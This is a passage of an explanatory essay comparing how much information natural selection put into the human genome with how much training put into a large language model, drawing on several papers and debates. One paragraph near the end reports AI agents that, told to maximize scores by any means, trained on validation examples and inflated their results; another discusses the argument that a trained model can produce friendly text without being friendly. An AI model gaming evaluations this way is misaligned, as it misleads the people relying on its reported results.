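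Evolution can also prepare a brain to learn a skill without giving it the finished skill. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) describes an experiment in which neural networks inherited their parents' starting weights but nothing their parents had learned. The researchers trained each network in a generation briefly on a task and selected the three that performed best afterwards. They discarded the learned weights and made the next generation by adding small random changes to those three networks' starting weights.

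One task was to learn the attributes of plants and animals, for example that a canary can sing and fly. Networks with random weights needed about 1,600 passes through the data, while networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Before training, however, the evolved networks did no better than random ones. Shuvaev and colleagues found the opposite on photographs, where networks started with a skill but learned at the usual speed. Innate ability and fast learning can therefore evolve separately.

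Selection could convey at most about 30 bits of information about the task per generation, because with 100 networks in each generation there are 161,700 possible sets of three parents and 5,151 ways to divide 100 children among them. Over the whole experiment, the limit is about 120,000 bits. The actual amount may be far smaller, because a good starting point can be simple. One reviewer suggested that evolution had merely made the network's internal responses to different items more distinct, which would make any set of attributes easier to learn.

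The editors of the journal *eLife* called the evidence incomplete. The reviewers asked for a comparison with networks that had received repeated short training and random changes but no selection. They also noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had modeled inherited starting points in 1987, and that later studies had used very similar methods. Another objection was that the child networks inherited every starting weight, whereas a real genome is too small to specify every synapse.

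A genome could instead specify the probabilities of different starting weights. *Double-Scoring* (2026) proposes selecting a few settings that control how random each layer's weights are, so that useful circuits are likely to appear by chance. It compares this to hoofed animals that can walk soon after birth. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the genomic network that generates probabilities for weights instead of fixed values.

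Selection can also act on the way a brain learns. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) evolves a compact set of rules for changing connections instead of the connections themselves. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) found that suitable starting weights reduced, and sometimes eliminated, the differences in how network designs learn. If the same advantage can come from different inherited features, it may be impossible to tell from an animal's learning ability alone whether its genome specifies a particular brain layout or particular starting connection strengths.

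### Which budget matches trained weights

In an artificial network, the design, the distribution of initial weights and the training method correspond most closely to what a genome provides. The training text corresponds to experience, and the file that holds the weights corresponds to the synapses. The match isn't exact because no animal starts with a random neural network, as *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) points out. A language model has to learn from text some things that an animal inherits, which is one reason some researchers compare its training to evolution.

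The closest equivalent to the information that training adds to a random network is the information that experience adds to a brain. The reference distribution would be the range of brains that the same genome could produce without that experience. Nobody can directly measure the information added by experience, but Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits for lasting memory covers part of it. That would be about one bit per 100,000 synapses.

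At a rough guess, the example model's requential code is 10^11 bits long, 100 times Landauer's estimate, even though the model's file is much smaller than the capacity of the synapses. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the code length can overstate what a model stores and memory tests miss many skills. But a large difference is plausible, because language models can answer questions about far more subjects than any one person can.

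About 250 million bases of the human genome appear to be under selection. At the earlier estimate of about 1 bit per base, they hold about 2.5 × 10^8 bits, which have to specify the whole body, not just the brain. These bits affect synapses mainly through growth and learning, so even counting all of them would not show how much an adult brain has learned.

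## Evolution and gradient descent compared on the same measures

Training appears to have put hundreds or thousands of times as much information into the example model as natural selection has put into the human genome. But the size of the gap depends on which quantity one counts, and for some quantities there is no gap.

### The example model's figures side by side

| Quantity | Bits | Bits per weight |
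|---|---|---|
| Training text, with every token equally likely | 2.7 × 10^14 | About 650 |
| Training text, encoded while the model trains | 4.1 to 4.3 × 10^13 | About 100 |
| File with 16 digits per weight | 6.5 × 10^12 | 16 |
| File with 4 digits per weight | 1.6 × 10^12 | 4 |
| Capacity for random tokens | 1.5 × 10^12 | 3.6 |
| Area between the loss curve and the final loss | 4.0 to 7.3 × 10^11 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
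| Requential code, as a rough guess | 10^11 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The largest figure is about 2,700 times the smallest, mainly because the top two rows include the text itself. The file sizes depend on the number format, and the capacity is the most the weights could hold. Only the area and the requential code estimate what ordinary training added, and the area probably overestimates it.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows which of these measures respond to learning. They trained models on 5 billion tokens each of random strings, repeating strings, images and text. A file that stores each weight with a fixed number of digits is equally long in all four cases. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, although random strings contain nothing to learn. The requential code was short for both random and repeating strings, longer for images and longest for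 text.

The requential code is therefore the best measure of what a model has learned, but its figure for the example model is extrapolated from models 400 times smaller, so a range of 10^11 to 10^12 bits is safer for comparisons.

### The human genome on the same measures

| Measure | Example model (bits) | Human genome or lineage (bits) | Model's figure divided by evolution's |
|---|---|---|---|
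| Full length of file or genome | 6.5 × 10^12 | 6.2 × 10^9 | 1,000 |
| Stored | 10^11 to 10^12 | 10^8 to 10^9 | 100 to 10,000 |
| Selected, added up over time | 10^11 | 6 × 10^8 | 170 |
| Transmitted, upper limit | 4 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^10 to 10^14 | 0.4 to 700 |
| Rate per update or generation | 83,000 | 7 to 30 | 3,000 to 12,000 |

The central estimate of the information stored in the genome is 2.5 × 10^8 bits, from about 250 million constrained bases at 1 bit each. The requential guess for the model is 10^11 bits, which is 400 times as large. Using the model's random-token capacity instead would raise the ratio to 6,000, but capacity is the most the model could store, while the genome figure estimates the information actually stored.

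The two counts also differ in how much redundancy they remove. A receiver can use as much computation as a whole training run to decode the requential code, whereas the genome's total counts each base separately. An encoding that stored duplicate genes as copies would need fewer bits for the genome, which would widen the gap.

Selected information depends on what would have happened without feedback. In requential coding, the feedback is the teacher's choice among the student's own samples, and the choices for the whole run total about 10^11 bits. This total never falls, even if the student later forgets, so it should be compared with everything selection has added to the human lineage, including what has since disappeared. The lineage gained about 600 million constrained bases in 500 million years, based on the turnover estimate of Rands and colleagues. At 1 bit per base, the training total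 is about 170 times as large.

Training text transmits information to the weights through gradients, which could have conveyed at most about 4 × 10^13 bits. The environment transmits information to the gene pool through births and deaths, and the limit depends on how much these can convey per generation. If the past 500 million years contained 100 million generations of five years each, then at 600 bits per generation, the limit that Hledík and colleagues calculated for humans, the total is 6 × 10^10 bits. But if a million animals were born in each generation, and each one's survival or death could convey a full bit, the total is 10^14 bits, which is more than the limit for training.

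Summing over all the organisms that ever lived can therefore reverse the comparison, but the total is a poor measure of how much information remains in the gene pool. Most of their deaths added nothing to the information from earlier deaths, or had no lasting effect on the gene pool.

### Per step, per example and per generation

The learning-rate schedule for the example model covered 1.2 million steps, according to *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026). Dividing 10^11 bits by 1.2 million gives about 83,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, per step. The human lineage has gained roughly 7 to 30 bits per generation since its split from chimpanzees. At 30 bits per generation, selection would need more than 3 billion generations to add 10^11 bits.

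The ratio falls to about 140 with the limit of 600 bits per generation, and rises to 83,000 with Worden's limit of about one bit. When Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte ceiling in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he still thought an average of around one bit fitted the observed pace of evolution, because species don't visibly gain thousands of bits per generation.

However, an update and a generation are not equivalent units. Each update used 16 million tokens for most of the run, whereas a human generation with an effective population of 10,000 involves far fewer individuals. The model gained about 0.006 bits per token, while selection added between 0.0007 and 0.003 bits per individual. This narrows the gap to a factor of between 2 and 9, although the actual number of births was probably higher than the effective population, which would lower the figure for selection.

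Another possible measure is computation per bit. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for the run, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. That is about 4 × 10^14 operations for each bit of the requential code. Evolution has no comparable figure, because nobody knows which events in an organism's life should count as operations.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: a wider channel

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argue that natural selection could learn only a handful of bits per generation and had to fit everything it learned into 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it junk. They say gradient descent learns far more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection does in a thousand generations.

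The estimates above support this. A thousand average updates add about 83 million bits to the example model, compared with 7,000 to 30,000 bits from a thousand generations of human evolution, or 600,000 at the limit. Their explanation, that gradient descent calculates a slope for each of billions of parameters, is less convincing, because all those slopes together can't convey more information than the batch of text they come from.

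Yudkowsky and Soares use the difference to explain why evolved minds and trained ones might reach different solutions. In their example, our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A few genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simple way to look friendly, and the genome had no room for a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so a trained model can produce friendly text without being friendly. They acknowledge that gradient descent also has some preference for simple solutions.

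That preference may be stronger than the number of weights suggests. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, larger models reached the same loss with shorter codes, so adding weights did not make the solutions more complex. But a code of 10^11 bits still has room for far more separate patterns than a genome with 2.5 × 10^8 bits. The bit counts support the idea that a genome has to be more compact, but they can't show whether compactness produces honesty.

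Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a "wild guess" that the example model, Llama 3.1 405B, is an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structures. The model has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in sequence, so it can take only about 500 sequential steps before producing a token. They add that models from 2025 already seemed less shallow. They also say that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks because it can change how a body is built, while gradient descent adjusts a fixed network design. Bit counts can't test their guess, because a long list of facts and an intricate procedure can have the same code length.

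### Pope and Byrnes: training as a lifetime of learning

Quintin Pope rejects evolution as a model for AI training in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that outpaces its developers' safety methods. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew far faster than evolution could change their genes.

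Pope attributes this growth to a peculiarity of evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but death erases nearly everything they have learned, and selection then changes the gene pool only slightly. Humans got around this loss by passing knowledge on through culture. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model and keep its weights, rather than deleting them after billions of learning steps and making one small change to the design. Pope therefore sees no similar loss for an AI to overcome, but still thinks rapid progress is possible by other routes, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

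To show how much faster learning is than evolution, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. If we instead use Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits for a person's lasting memory, one ten-thousandth is 100,000 bits, which is 3,000 to 14,000 times the genome's gain per generation, even counting only one person. Pope's factor may be too high, but his conclusion that culture is much faster than evolution still holds.

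The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pairs the same things for a different reason in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the human genome to the source code for training a program to play Pac-Man, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained program. He compares evolution to the engineers who write the code.

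Byrnes expects people to keep designing learning algorithms. Automated search works well for programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few general principles, so people can design them directly.

The choice also depends on what a genome is thought to mostly do. Replying to a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), Byrnes wrote that evolution mainly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He contrasted this with a view, associated with the psychologist Steven Pinker, that such learning is less important. He placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that view.

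### Buckman: training as evolution

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman takes the opposite position in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He likens training to evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Evolution and training are both slow, use enormous amounts of experience and can wipe out old abilities while adding new ones. Human learning and in-context learning can both work from a handful of examples.

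Experience could change the gene pool only by changing how many offspring an animal left. An ancestor that saw a thousand wolves had the same effect on the gene pool as one that saw ten if both left the same number of offspring. Buckman says that evolution compresses an unfathomable amount of ancestral experience into DNA, but the amount of experience is a poor guide to how much information selection put there.

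The quantities in the second half of the analogy also differ greatly in size. The example model can take in up to 128,000 tokens at once, or roughly 350,000 bits at about 2.7 bits per token. Landauer's estimate for lasting human memory is almost 3,000 times larger.

Buckman concedes that language models have more parameters than human DNA has bases, and that they are much more capable at the start of a conversation than a baby is at birth. One reader replied that parameter counts are inflated because dense layers suit the hardware, and that the real core of a model is probably much smaller. The requential estimates also indicate that parameter counts overstate what models learn, but there is still a gap between models and the genome under those estimates.

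The choice of measure changes the ratio of stored information more than the choice between these analogies does. The model's 10^11 bits are 400 times the 2.5 × 10^8 bits in the genome, if training is compared to evolution, and 100 times the 10^9 bits of lasting memory, if it is compared to a lifetime of learning. The genome and memory figures are both too uncertain for this difference to favor either analogy. The analogies matter more for predictions about how AI will develop, which depend on how the learning processes are arranged.

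### Text and culture

The training text contains results that people have already found, so the rate at which a model learns from it is closer to a rate of copying than of discovery. For example, a model can learn the melting point of a metal from a web page instead of from an experiment.

Natural selection had no such text. Reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards is a closer match to it, because each result, like an animal's survival or death, conveys at most one bit. With this feedback, the limit on information per trial is no higher for gradient descent than for selection.

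Comparing the model with the genome also counts culture on one side only, because the model's weights contain what it learned from books and websites. Krakauer argues that evolved learning can overcome the limit on how fast information flows from the environment into genes. Adding the written record makes the human side larger than the model's. The example model's training text alone takes about 4 × 10^13 bits to encode, some 400 times the length of the model's requential code, though most of those bits encode incidental wording.

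### How many bits human design adds

People also chose the example model's training data. Meta's researchers filtered web pages, removed duplicates and trained classifiers, partly on an earlier model's judgments, to find high-quality text. They trained small models on different mixtures of data to predict which would work best for a large one. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. These choices affected the weights, so the bit counts include their effects as part of what training wrote. The counts exclude the network's design and the training program, which sender and receiver already share.

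Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, estimated how many bits it takes to describe the design of ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier. They imagined an expert who knew everything discovered before a particular test set was created but nothing discovered since, and wrote the shortest instructions they could that would let this expert reproduce the classifier. The instructions took 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether the expert already knew an important earlier classifier.

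AI agents have since made it possible to test such short descriptions directly. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had an agent based on Anthropic's Claude search for good ways to train models. Another agent compressed each successful strategy into a short message, and a fresh agent had to reproduce the result from that message and the training data.

One agent's strategy for training a language model contained about 30 nonstandard choices, but fresh agents could match its performance after receiving a message of 16 tokens, which is at most 272 bits at 17 bits per token. With 8 tokens, their performance dropped sharply. Without a message, they did only as well as the first agent's first attempt.

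The messages are short because the agents already know a great deal about machine learning. A receiver without that knowledge would need a far longer explanation, so the few hundred bits for a design can't be compared with the 2.5 × 10^8 bits of a genome, which are counted from random DNA. If Byrnes is right that source code corresponds to the genome, a fair comparison would have to assume equally little prior knowledge for both, and nobody has made that calculation.

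### More bits do not mean more optimization

How useful a bit is depends on what it describes and on what the system already contains, so these ratios don't show that training applies more optimization pressure than evolution did. A network that memorizes random tokens can store 3.6 bits per weight without becoming better at anything else, while a 208-bit update made a pretrained model much better at mathematics.

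Bertran and colleagues also measured how little feedback a successful search needs. In one version of their experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat its previous best on a validation set, which is a set of examples reserved for comparing models. For a search with up to 50 attempts and seven improvements, there were at most about 14 million possible sequences of yes-or-no answers up to the last improvement, so those answers conveyed less than 24 bits. Across all eight tasks in the study, agents with this feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores.

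More information could even be harmful. When the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize their scores by any means, the agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, results were more than 10% better on the validation examples than on a separate set. Fresh agents given a 128-token description of the strategy could not reproduce the inflated scores, because the extra bits described particular validation examples and did not help with new ones.

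### Optimization power needs a goal

Yudkowsky proposed a more direct measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without optimization. The optimization power behind an outcome is

log2(1 / default probability of an outcome at least as good).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes. If a process achieves the second best, the default probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, so the process has 2 bits of optimization power. Bernstein and Yue's information content is the same quantity for a network whose goal is to fit all its training examples.

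A short code for a trained student puts an upper limit on its optimization power. Random bits fed into the decoder for a 10^11-bit requential code would produce that exact student with a probability of about 1 in 2^(10^11). The chance of producing any student with an equal or lower loss is at least as high, so the student's optimization power is at most about 10^11 bits relative to random input as the default. It could be much lower, because many other messages might produce an equally good student.

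The same reasoning gives a surprisingly low figure for the human genome if genomes are ranked by how many descendants they can leave. *E. coli* can leave far more descendants than people, and its whole genome, about 4.6 million bases at 2 bits each, takes about 9 million bits to write out. If the default distribution includes short genomes, a genome at least as good as the human one therefore requires no more than about 10 million bits of luck. Ranking genomes by how well they build a human body would give a much larger figure.

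The measure depends as much on the default distribution as on the goal. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the measure depends on the surroundings as well as the optimizer. A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Replacing the ranks with numerical values can make the result depend on an arbitrary scale, or on a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening.

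The measure also leaves out effort. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the formula doesn't include the number of trials, so a process that succeeds on its tenth try can score the same as one that needs a billion. The measure also doesn't determine who or what deserves the credit. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, but the program had to find good moves in every game. For a language model, one could likewise credit the engineers, the training run or the people who wrote the training text.

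Even with agreed default distributions, the results for evolution and gradient descent would not be on a common scale. Selection favors organisms that leave more offspring, while gradient descent favors weights that predict the next token better. Neither goal gives a useful ranking that includes both bacteria and language models. A mathematics exam could rank models and people together, but a person's score also depends on years of schooling, so it would not isolate what natural selection contributed.
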